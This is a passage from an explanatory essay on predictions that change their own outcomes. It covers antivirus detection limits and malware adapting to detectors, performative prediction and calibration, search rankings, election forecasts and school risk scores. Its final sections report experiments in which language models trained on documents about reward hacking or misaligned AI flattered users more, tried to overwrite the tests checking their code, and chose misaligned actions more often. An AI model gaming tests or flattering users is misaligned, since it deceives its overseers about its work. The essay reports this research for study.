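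Bueno and colleagues estimate that a person needs a couple of hours to analyse one sample. At that rate, 450,000 samples a day would occupy more than 110,000 full-time analysts. But most of these files are probably variants of existing programs, because packers can automatically produce endless versions of the same program. In Valmari's theorems, hard instances are common because one contrary program has many padded copies, the kind that malware authors make on purpose.

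Antivirus products do well in independent tests:

- In AV-TEST's *Endurance test of 15 security solutions for corporate users*, which ran from March to August 2025, seven of the 15 products had a perfect score for detecting malware.
- AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), from a Polish lab, covers 12 products and 334 malware samples from the internet. On average the products blocked 100% of the samples, most of them at the web layer and only 2% at runtime.
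- From February to May 2026, the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives tested 20 products. Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats with no false alarms, and an ESET product blocked 98.5% with two, according to figures that a forum user quotes in *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*.

Labs measure false alarms because false alarms can make a product unusable. *17 endpoint security packages for Windows 11 put to the test* (Selinger, 2025) describes an AV-TEST evaluation with over 20,000 malware samples and 900,000 harmless files. A product that wrongly flagged one harmless file in 10,000 would raise 90 false alarms in that test. AV-Comparatives gives products a lower award if they raise many false alarms (*Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*), and notes that no product is immune from them (*Details of False Alarms*, 2026).

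None of this conflicts with Cohen's theorem, which implies only that every detector errs on some program. The scores support the rarity view to the extent that the tests resemble what users encounter. But they have the same weakness as the software verification competition: a lab can only test products on malware that someone has already recognised, so an attack doesn't lower any product's score while it goes unnoticed.

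A missed file also doesn't always mean a successful attack. AV-TEST's *Endurance test 32 security solutions for 6 months in the ATP test* follows simulated attacks with ransomware and data-stealing programs through several stages. Recognising the malware is only the first stage, and a product that fails there can still stop the attack later.

### Adapting to detectors by trial

No documented malware seems to contain a complete antivirus product and do the opposite of what that product predicts. Such a program would be large and slow, and the embedded copy would make it easy to recognise. It would also be unnecessary, because a malware writer can run the detector before releasing the malware.

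Cohen gives a simple example of such adaptation. One of his viruses marks infected programs with the first line "1234567", and a detector refuses to run any program that starts with that line. An attacker who knows this can change the mark to "123456". The virus works as before, but the detector no longer recognises it.

This is feedback, since the prediction influences which program the attacker releases. But the attacker keeps the program's behaviour fixed and changes its text until the prediction is wrong, whereas the contradictory virus, CV, keeps its text fixed and changes its behaviour to make the prediction wrong. No improvement to D can prevent the error CV creates, as long as CV can run the improved version. The attacker searches for errors that the detector already makes, and a better detector leaves fewer of them to find.

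A high detection rate therefore gives less protection against an attacker who can test first. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the variants of some program, and each variant's chance of getting through is independent of the others. The attacker will need about 100 tries on average, or about 1,000 if the detector catches 99.9%, and a computer can make either number of tries quickly. Real variants aren't independent, and a detector that recognises a feature they share may catch them all, so the attacker may have to change something that is hard to change. Antivirus companies can also keep part of the detector on their own computers, where they can notice someone submitting hundreds of similar files.

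Once an author has released a program, its text is fixed, and the company can respond by adding that text to its list of known malware. Like Valmari's patched testers, the updated detector still has other hard instances, and the malware may have done its damage before the update.

The 1990s article *Virus antivirus coevolution* already attributed the growing sophistication of viruses partly to improvements in antivirus products. It counted more than 10,000 DOS viruses by November 1996. Some virus writers also seem to have kept up with the theory. Ferrie and Ször (2001) report in *Zmist Opportunities* that a virus writer published an article called "Undetectable Virus Technology" a few months after Chess and White presented their result.

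Defenders can also be the ones who defeat a prediction. Cohen discusses a malicious compiler that recognises the password-checking program and inserts a backdoor into it. The compiler has to predict what the code it is given will do, so a defender can write a password program that looks so different that the compiler fails to recognise it in the time it has. Cohen adds that an attacker who knew exactly how the defender did this could easily get around it.

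### Whether the theorem explains the arms race

On the rarity view, Cohen's theorem is irrelevant, and attackers succeed because they are inventive. They don't use contradictory viruses, and the errors they exploit are ordinary gaps in the detectors. The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that catches every virus and raises false alarms only about programs like CV. Flagging CV is an error only because CV then does nothing, and nobody needs such a program.

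A more recent theorem has the same weakness. *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification* (Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any formal system that models a detector, there are infinitely many programs the system can't prove to be malware or harmless. One example attaches malicious code to a 7,910-state machine, and the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether that machine halts. If the axioms are consistent, code that waits for the machine to halt will never run, so it makes no difference to the user whether the detector flags it. Liagkou and colleagues also prove that infinitely many real malware programs escape any such system, but accept that "theoretical impossibility does not imply impossibility in practice".

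On the routine view, the theorem explains why the contest has no final winner. The inventiveness of virus writers accounts for the failure of each detector so far, but it doesn't show that the next one will fail too, whereas the theorem covers every detector anyone will ever write. The routine view also fits the industry, where companies sell subscriptions to a product they update constantly and nobody expects them to finish. Cohen himself expected a "game" that the two sides could play back and forth, with an unclear outcome in all but the simplest cases.

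Attackers could lose even if no one builds a perfect detector. Attacks would only have to cost more than they earn, and no theorem about undecidability rules that out. The theorem also doesn't show that attackers can find a detector's errors easily. They can because scanners have to be fast, attackers can test their programs first, and new versions of old malware take almost no effort to make.

The time-limited version of the diagonal argument comes closer to the real situation. A scanner has a moment to judge a program that may run for months, so every such scanner misjudges or can't classify some programs. Attackers deliberately look for these programs, as the routine view predicts, but they rarely need self-reference to find them because much simpler tricks have worked so far. Even if someone invented a perfect detector that took a week per file, most users would still need a fast one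 and attackers would still test against the fast one, so the contest would probably go on much as before.

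## Forecasts that change the outcome they forecast

People can make a traffic report or an economic forecast wrong by reacting to it, even though most of them, unlike virus writers trying to fool a detector, don't want it to be wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible. He argued that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast.

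Morgenstern was right that public forecasts influence events, but it doesn't follow that they must be wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples of forecasts that make themselves false and forecasts that make themselves more likely to come true. If a traffic service forecasts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

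### Forecasts that survive publication

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

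Suppose a transport agency forecasts the chance p that a bridge will be jammed tomorrow. Some drivers stay away when they hear a high figure, so the actual chance is 0.7 − 0.4p. If the agency publishes 0.7, the chance falls to 0.42 and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 0.5, the chance is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and the forecast is right. We can find this fixed point by solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

Such a fixed point exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome as little as we like. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. Then R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, R(p) − p must equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed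 point theorem gives the same result.

The argument doesn't require people to cooperate. The drivers in the example do the opposite of what the agency forecasts, but gradually. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those that already affect private predictions.

A fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it, may exist without anyone knowing where it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that the forecaster would have to know the whole response, including how far people believe the forecast. If only half the drivers listen to the agency, the chance of a jam might be 0.7 − 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The fixed point is then about 0.58, and a forecast of 0.5 is too low.

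The agency could also search by trial and error, each day publishing the chance of a jam that resulted from the previous day's forecast. Starting from 0.7, it would publish 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505, cutting the distance to 0.5 by 60% at each step. But if a forecast of p made the chance of a jam 1 − p, the same method would produce 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 forever, although 0.5 is again a fixed point.

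*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a realistic model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### A threshold leaves no fixed point

Now suppose the city sends traffic officers to the bridge whenever the forecast p is 0.5 or more. The officers always prevent the jam, and without them it always happens. The jam therefore happens exactly when p is below 0.5. Bob, the test subject in Askell's thought experiment, follows the same rule.

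No forecast comes true in this case, because a jam follows any forecast below 0.5 and a clear road follows any other. The least wrong forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5. As with Ismael's box of lights, better data wouldn't help.

The size of the jump in the response determines how wrong the best forecast must be. In an election with 1,000 voters, the result changes in whole votes. If voters switch one at a time as the forecast changes, each jump is a tenth of a percentage point, and some forecast is off by no more than about half of that. The city's response jumps from 1 to 0, so the unavoidable error is a thousand times larger.

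Making a steep response continuous creates a fixed point, but this doesn't help in practice because the agency would have to hit it almost exactly. Suppose the chance of a jam falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The fixed point is 0.5, but a forecast of 0.501 lowers the chance to 0.45, and 0.505 lowers it to 0.25.

In practice, people who act on forecasts often need a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

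### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster who can't be right about each event might still get the frequencies right. Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast with probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. This is a modest standard. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose forecast follows from the past by a fixed rule, meets even this standard for every possible sequence of weather. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives the counterexample, in which it rains on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%. The forecasts therefore average less than 50% on the days when it rains and at least 50% on the days when it doesn't. At least one of these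 groups of days keeps growing forever, and the forecasts in it never match the frequency of rain.

This weather doesn't have to react to anything, because someone could calculate it in advance, like Legg's contrary sequences.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way out in 1998, by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the setting as a daily game:

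1. The forecaster chooses a set of possible forecasts and the probability of issuing each.
2. The adversary sees these probabilities, as well as everything that happened on earlier days, and chooses the chance of rain.
3. Chance then determines the forecast and the weather at the same time.

For any margin of error, the forecaster has a method that keeps the expected calibration error within that margin in the long run, whatever the adversary does. The calibration error is the average gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, weighted by the number of such days.

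The adversary in this game chooses the weather without seeing which forecast the forecaster has randomly drawn. If it could see the forecast, it could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 0.5, and the error would stay large however the forecaster randomised.

### How forecast hedging works

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method for the randomised game. For each forecast value, the forecaster keeps a surplus, which is the number of rainy days on which they used that value minus the number the value implies. Suppose they have forecast 40% on 20 days, and it rained on 11 of them instead of 8. The surplus at 40% is +3. They have also forecast 50% on 20 days, and it rained on 9 instead of 10, so the surplus at 50% is −1.

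The forecaster now chooses 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the two surpluses cancel on average. The damage to the track record is the surplus multiplied by the day's error, since the record gets worse when the new error has the same sign as the old ones. If it rains, the expected damage is 1/4 × 3 × 0.6 − 3/4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075. If it stays dry, it is −1/4 × 3 × 0.4 + 3/4 × 1 × 0.5, which is also 0.075. The adversary therefore has no reason to prefer rain or dry weather. Simply forecasting 40% would cause damage of 1.8 if it rained.

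The remaining 0.075 comes from the gap between the two forecasts, and it would be a tenth as large if they were one percentage point apart. The surplus can't be negative for forecasts of 0% or positive for forecasts of 100%, so either some value has a surplus of exactly zero and the forecaster can use it, or the surplus changes sign between two neighbouring values and the forecaster can use that pair. A version of this method that uses average errors instead of totals keeps the long-run calibration error within half the distance between neighbouring values.

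Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only makes up for errors in the past record and does not predict tomorrow's weather. This explains how a forecaster can achieve good calibration against an adversary whose choices are unpredictable, and why good calibration means so little. They suggest we should not be surprised that many published forecasts are well calibrated, given how easy this is to achieve.

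V'yugin found that randomising has a limit when the forecaster uses only values at least some fixed distance apart, such as whole percentages. An adversary that sees the probability of each forecast, but not the one drawn, can make it dry whenever a forecast above 0.5 is more likely than not, and rainy otherwise. The average error, either for the forecasts above 0.5 or for the rest, then keeps returning to at least a quarter of that distance, which is 0.25 percentage points for whole percentages. To make the error vanish, the forecaster must use ever finer values.

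### When the adversary sees the forecast

The randomised results don't cover forecasts that people hear before they act, so Foster and Hart weaken the test for this case. Classic calibration keeps a separate record for each forecast value, so days with a forecast of 69.9% don't count towards the record for 70%. The weaker test, continuous calibration, spreads each day over neighbouring records, in proportions that change continuously with the forecast. A deterministic forecaster can pass every test of this kind, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

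The threshold adversary shows how much weaker a continuous test is. If the forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, it rains after every 49% forecast and stays dry after every 51% forecast. Under a test that separates the two values, the forecasts are off by 51 percentage points in both groups. A continuous test blends nearby values, so it compares an average forecast of 50% with rain on half the days. If the forecaster moves the two values ever closer to 50%, the error on every continuous test goes to zero.

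Foster and Hart argue that people who use forecasts lose little from this, because someone close to the point of indifference doesn't much care which decision they take. Against the threshold adversary, their argument holds only if people's decisions also change gradually with the forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Someone who tosses a coin when the forecast is close to 50% will choose correctly about half the time.

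The forecaster can also stay deterministic by giving a narrow interval, such as "between 49% and 51%", instead of a single probability. Gupta and Ramdas judge each interval by whichever end is closer to what happened, so a rainy day counts towards the record for 51% and a dry day towards the record for 49%. With intervals two points wide, the calibration error beyond a margin of one point is at most 0.005 after 10,000 days, whatever the adversary does. No forecaster in the randomised game can guarantee that its error shrinks this fast.

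| Test | Forecaster | What the adversary sees before acting | Can the forecaster always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic calibration | Deterministic | The forecast | No |
| Classic calibration | Randomised | The probabilities, but not the realised forecast | Yes, within any chosen margin |
| Classic calibration | Randomised | The realised forecast | No |
| Continuous calibration | Deterministic | The forecast | Yes |
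| Calibration of narrow intervals | Deterministic | The interval | Yes, within the margin |

Public forecasts of the continuous kind can even guide the people whose behaviour they predict. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a learning process in which all the players of a game use a shared forecast to choose their actions. The forecast comes from a deterministic algorithm that is calibrated in a similar, weaker sense.

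### Valid forecasts without a continuous response

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, but they did not show how to find it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) drops the continuity assumption and gives a method for finding correct forecasts.

The setting is closer to machine learning than to weather forecasting. A forecaster sees features of a person, such as age and smoking history, and predicts an outcome, such as heart disease. The prediction can't affect the features, but it may affect the outcome in any way, and even a small change in the prediction may make the outcome jump. The forecaster doesn't know how people respond to forecasts and can only publish them and observe what follows.

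A forecaster is valid, in Perdomo's sense, if its weighted average error is close to zero under every test in a chosen collection. Each test c(x, p) assigns each case a weight based on the person's features x and the forecast p, and the average of c(x, p) × (outcome − p) must be between −ε and ε for a given margin ε. If the only test weights all cases equally, the forecasts just have to be right on average, as in the work of 1954. Richer collections also check the forecasts for smokers, for people over sixty, or for cases with forecasts near 30%.

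Perdomo's method starts from an algorithm that passes the tests against an adversary that sees each forecast. One such algorithm, published in 2005 by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, uses forecast hedging. For each possible forecast p, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with forecasts close to p. It then publishes a p for which the sum is zero. The learner runs the algorithm on n real cases and keeps the n forecasting rules it used along the way. For each new person, it picks one of them at random.

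The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, which is the fastest rate possible. For 100 tests at 99% confidence, Perdomo's bound guarantees a margin of 0.05 after roughly 200,000 cases. The computing time is similar to that of ordinary machine learning.

This is consistent with Oakes and Dawid, even though the city's threshold is one of the responses the theorem allows, because the algorithm needs tests that change continuously with the forecast. It doesn't have to pass a test that separates forecasts below 0.5 from the rest. Perdomo drops the assumption that people respond smoothly, but the algorithm relies on a similar assumption about how we check the forecasts.

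### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasts can pass all these tests and still be useless. If the forecasts alternate between 0.49 and 0.51 in the example of the city's threshold, the jam happens after 0.49 but not after 0.51, so the squared error is always (1 − 0.49)² = 0.51² = 0.2601. Jams happen on half the days, so a constant guess of 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 on the same days. The forecasts therefore explain none of the variance in the outcomes.

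Yet anyone who knows the threshold can predict the outcome exactly by expecting the opposite of each forecast. The forecaster can't use this to improve, because publishing a corrected forecast would change the outcome.

No forecaster can do better than a squared error of about 0.25 against this threshold, but much better forecasts are available in Perdomo's own example. If the forecaster publishes p, the chance of the event is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. People in this example believe almost anything, so the chance of the event ends up within 0.01 of whatever the forecaster publishes. The small jump at 0.5 removes the fixed point, but a forecaster can randomize between 0.5 and a value just above it and pass every continuous test. The event then happens half the time and the squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always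 published 1 would see the event happen 99% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Research on performative prediction, in which predictions influence what they predict, has separate names for the two kinds of success in this example. Let D(f) be the data that arise when people respond to a forecaster f, and let L(h, D) be the average loss, such as squared error, of a forecaster h on data D.

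- f is performatively stable if L(f, D(f)) ≤ L(h, D(f)) for every alternative h. No alternative would have done better on the data that f produced.
- f is performatively optimal if L(f, D(f)) ≤ L(h, D(h)) for every alternative h. No alternative would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

It is easy to check whether a forecaster is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the result is any better. Current data generally can't show whether it is optimal, because they don't include people's responses to other forecasters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges our beliefs.

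Perdomo proves that valid forecasts are stable, but not necessarily optimal, when the outcome is a yes-or-no event and the loss is the squared error, provided that the collection of tests covers the alternatives. Suppose a platform gives more prominence to videos with a higher predicted chance p of being watched, so that the actual chance a visitor watches is 0.2 + 0.6p. The prediction matches the actual chance only at p = 0.5, where the expected squared error is 0.25, the largest for any prediction. If the platform predicts 1, visitors watch 80% of the time and the error is 0.2, the same as if it predicts 0.

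Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce the loss. Learning means fitting current conditions better, and steering means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A platform that predicts 1 for every video has learned nothing about its visitors, and its forecasts score better only because it has changed what they watch. A standard that rewards accuracy alone can reward manipulation, so we shouldn't always prefer the stronger notion of success.

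The training method determines which of these a system pursues. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI system that answers questions, is scored for accuracy, and can influence the world through its answers. In the video example, a system that accounts for its influence when adjusting a forecast of 0.6 will keep raising it until it reaches 1. A system that treats the outcome as given will lower its forecast, because visitors watch only 56% of the time, and will end up at 0.5.

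Ordinary retraining doesn't always settle on one forecast. In the threshold case, a model first forecasts 0 and a jam follows. After retraining on that outcome, it forecasts 1 and the road stays clear, so the next retraining returns it to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. Farina and Perdomo show that using the whole history solves this problem. If the model forecasts the average of all past outcomes, its forecasts begin 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach 0.5.

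Their general theorem covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss eventually matches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight, to within any margin we choose. If a learner picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond, and it allows predictions to change people's features as well as their outcomes.

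Randomising matters here because a single stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo also cite a 2026 result that finding one is PPAD-hard when people respond strongly enough, even if their response is continuous. Problems in the class PPAD always have solutions, often by an argument like Brouwer's, but nobody knows a fast method for solving the hardest ones. Farina and Perdomo leave open when stable models are also optimal.

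### Whether an agent needs more than calibration

Approximation therefore allows a weaker kind of success, in which forecasts are right on average, under many tests at once, however the audience responds. But no amount of approximation makes each forecast close to its outcome in the threshold case.

Averages are enough for an insurer that sets one premium for 100,000 customers, none of whom reacts to the last decimal place, but not for a bookmaker. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets at the forecast price, and each ticket pays $1 if the bridge is jammed. At 49 cents, the bridge jams, so a gambler who knows about the threshold buys a ticket and collects $1. At 51 cents, the bridge stays clear, so the gambler sells a ticket and pays out nothing. The bookmaker loses 51 cents each time, or $51 over 100 days, even though the forecasts pass the blended tests.

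If the bookmaker had chosen between the two prices at random and kept the choice secret until the event was over, the gambler would have had no advantage, but customers can't use a price they don't know. An agent whose actions reveal its forecast to rivals has the same problem, and needs to be right in each case or act unpredictably. Reflective oracles, a theoretical device for agents that reason about one another, also randomise where an answer would otherwise contradict itself. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computation, applies a similar idea to forecasts about one's own future forecasts.

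Many agents, however, want an outcome more than an accurate forecast. If the transport agency wants a clear road, it should publish 0.5 or more, and the officers will prevent the jam. To choose well, it needs to know what would follow each forecast it might publish. Those conditional predictions can all be correct, such as a jam after 0.4 and a clear road after 0.6. The threshold rules out only an unconditional forecast that stays accurate after the agency publishes it.

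This solution works only if the response stays the same once the agency understands it. City officials who learned that the agency was choosing its forecasts for their effect might stop sending officers at a forecast of 0.5, and the conditional predictions would then be wrong too. If people keep adjusting in this way, the agency has to predict how they reason about its own reasoning, which it can't do with a fixed table of responses.

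## How often predictions change outcomes in practice

The routine view holds only if predictions regularly change the events they are about. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted event more likely, self-defeating if it makes the event less likely, and inert if it doesn't change its likelihood. A contrary program is the extreme self-defeating case.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on the subject and concluded that feedback occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, more cautiously write that it is "not as rare an occurrence as one may think". Both papers give plausible examples. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Such examples explain how feedback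 can arise, but measuring its strength requires varying the prediction and observing what follows.

### Search results

A search engine's ranking is a prediction of what the user is looking for. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click on. They built a browser extension that sometimes rearranged the results before the page appeared, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

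Google's top result received 43% of the clicks when it stayed in first place. Its share fell to 24% when it swapped places with the second result, and by 27 percentage points when it swapped with the third. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, so they may not be typical users, but the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The effect is weaker for adverts. *Performative Power* (2022) cites data in which an advert in the top slot gets 21% more clicks than one in the second.

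Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. An engine that evaluated its rankings only by clicks would therefore score each of these arrangements as roughly correct, which makes them close to stable in the sense of the previous section. Relevance also affected clicks, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there. Only the random swaps could separate the effect of relevance from the effect of position.

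Self-fulfilling predictions are hard to notice because they look correct in the records. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient dies and the records count the prediction as correct. Hospitals also use models to predict which patients will soon have to return, and a high score can prompt a follow-up visit that keeps the patient at home. The records then count a useful prediction as an error. We can't tell from an error rate alone whether predictions are affecting outcomes, or in which direction.

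### Election forecasts and turnout

Forecasters often express the same polling data either as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning. In an experiment with 4,151 Americans, *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) described a hypothetical Senate race in which one candidate could expect 55% of the vote, which corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those shown the chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

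In an experiment on whether forecasts affect turnout, 1,171 people played a voting game. Each player started with $15, joined one of two teams, and saw a forecast before deciding whether to pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect, but they only ranged from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to detect.

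The finding is disputed. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on people's intention to vote in four studies with 854 participants (Gelman 2020, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*). Westwood and colleagues reply that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that 93% of the people in their own survey said they would vote whatever forecast they saw. Gelman considers Urminsky's samples too small to settle the question and doesn't know whether forecasts can change the result of an election.

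Even if forecasts lower turnout, they may not change who wins, because the result stays the same if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the effect differed between likely winners and likely losers. A forecast defeats itself only if it keeps a larger share of the leader's supporters at home than of the opponent's. Westwood and colleagues suspect that this happened in 2016, because the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences and Hillary Clinton was the favourite. They infer this from the audiences and from surveys, and did not measure the effect on votes.

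Forecasts can also influence other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight's model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. During that time, the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt also rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose slightly. The mistaken forecast moved these prices within minutes, though it couldn't change ballots already cast.

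### Accurate warnings with little effect

Some predictions are made so that people will act to prevent the predicted outcome. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave each public middle school student a score for the chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. Schools were supposed to help the high-risk students first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the results for about 215,000 students.

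The labels predicted graduation well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. To measure the effect of the label itself, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, since these students are almost identical except that one group receives the more serious label. Among 1,888 students near the upper cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). The true effect could therefore be zero or as large as the gap between a weak school and a strong one.

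One explanation is that schools did little with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says the state never told schools how to act on a score or systematically collected data on what they did. About a third of districts didn't regularly log in to see the scores, although the estimate above leaves out districts that never logged in. Randomised trials elsewhere also found little effect. In one with 73 schools, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but didn't change suspensions or low grades.

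The scores were often badly wrong. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. The estimated effect of a label is far too small to explain this gap, so most of it probably has another cause. Inaccurate predictions about people are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the predictions changed the outcomes.

It can be hard to tell in advance how a prediction will affect its own outcome. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a teacher who warns students that they will fail. The warning may prompt them to study and so turn out false, but after too many false warnings the students stop listening, and the prediction can then lose its effect on the outcome.

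### Drifting into self-fulfilling predictions

Wisconsin wanted its predictions to change outcomes, but a system that learns from data might make self-fulfilling predictions unintentionally. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine trained only to predict accurately, whose makers begin to worry that it will favour self-fulfilling predictions.

In a reply, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that this would not happen by default. A stock analyst might think that a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month, but realise before publishing that the column could cause investors to sell and so correct the price. The analyst then looks for a different column that will remain true once people have read it. Ordinary prediction software doesn't take this step. It looks for patterns in data, and if the data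 mention the software itself, it treats that part like any other.

Lukas Finnveden objected that the answer depends on how the machine is trained. If the training data are a fixed set of past cases, the machine's predictions can't affect them, and Maxwell is right. If the machine predicts the future and its makers adjust it according to what happens, its predictions help create the data. A training method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that work will then favour self-fulfilling predictions. The standard method, which calculates each adjustment as if the outcome were fixed, doesn't favour them in the same way. Treutlein and Hudson's work on stop-gradients also shows this.

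Demski replied that a system can arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without any such search. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the patterns, and its next predictions reinforce them, although neither the person nor the machine is trying to make the predictions come true.

Vanessa Kosoy describes a simple model with two outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no influence on the outcome. It estimates from experience how often B happens, and predicts B that often. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate goes up. Kosoy sketches a proof that the machine eventually predicts B every time. This happens only because predicting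 B is slightly more effective at bringing about B than predicting A is at bringing about A, and it would happen even if A were much better for everyone.

How long this takes depends on the machine's memory. If it gives every past round equal weight, the share of A predictions after t rounds is roughly proportional to t to the power −0.01. Halving that share takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds, so the drift would never matter. If the machine instead learns only from the latest large batch of rounds, each batch reduces the share by 1%, and it halves after 69 batches. Systems that regularly retrain on recent data are therefore much more affected by weak feedback than systems that learn from their whole history. With strong feedback, where A happens only half the time after a prediction of A, even the machine with the long memory would halve the share each time the number of rounds quadrupled.

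### Language models and predictions about AI

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about how AI systems will behave, such as stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people. If a model learns from this text what an AI system is like and acts accordingly, the predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether describing a model's behaviour in its training data changes that behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent reward hacker and the other saying it never does this. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. Models trained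 on the first set flattered users more and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Models trained on the second set behaved the same as before or better. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the worst behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier stage of training, when a model first learns language. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text that discussed AI to varying degrees. Adding documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

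In these experiments, the feedback was only self-fulfilling, and both the pessimistic and the optimistic predictions partly came true. The researchers added artificial documents in high concentrations, so the experiments don't show how much existing text contributes to the behaviour of the largest models. They do show that a developer can choose between predictions that would each make themselves more accurate, and that this choice involves what the system should be like as well as what is true.

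### How close real feedback comes to a contrary program

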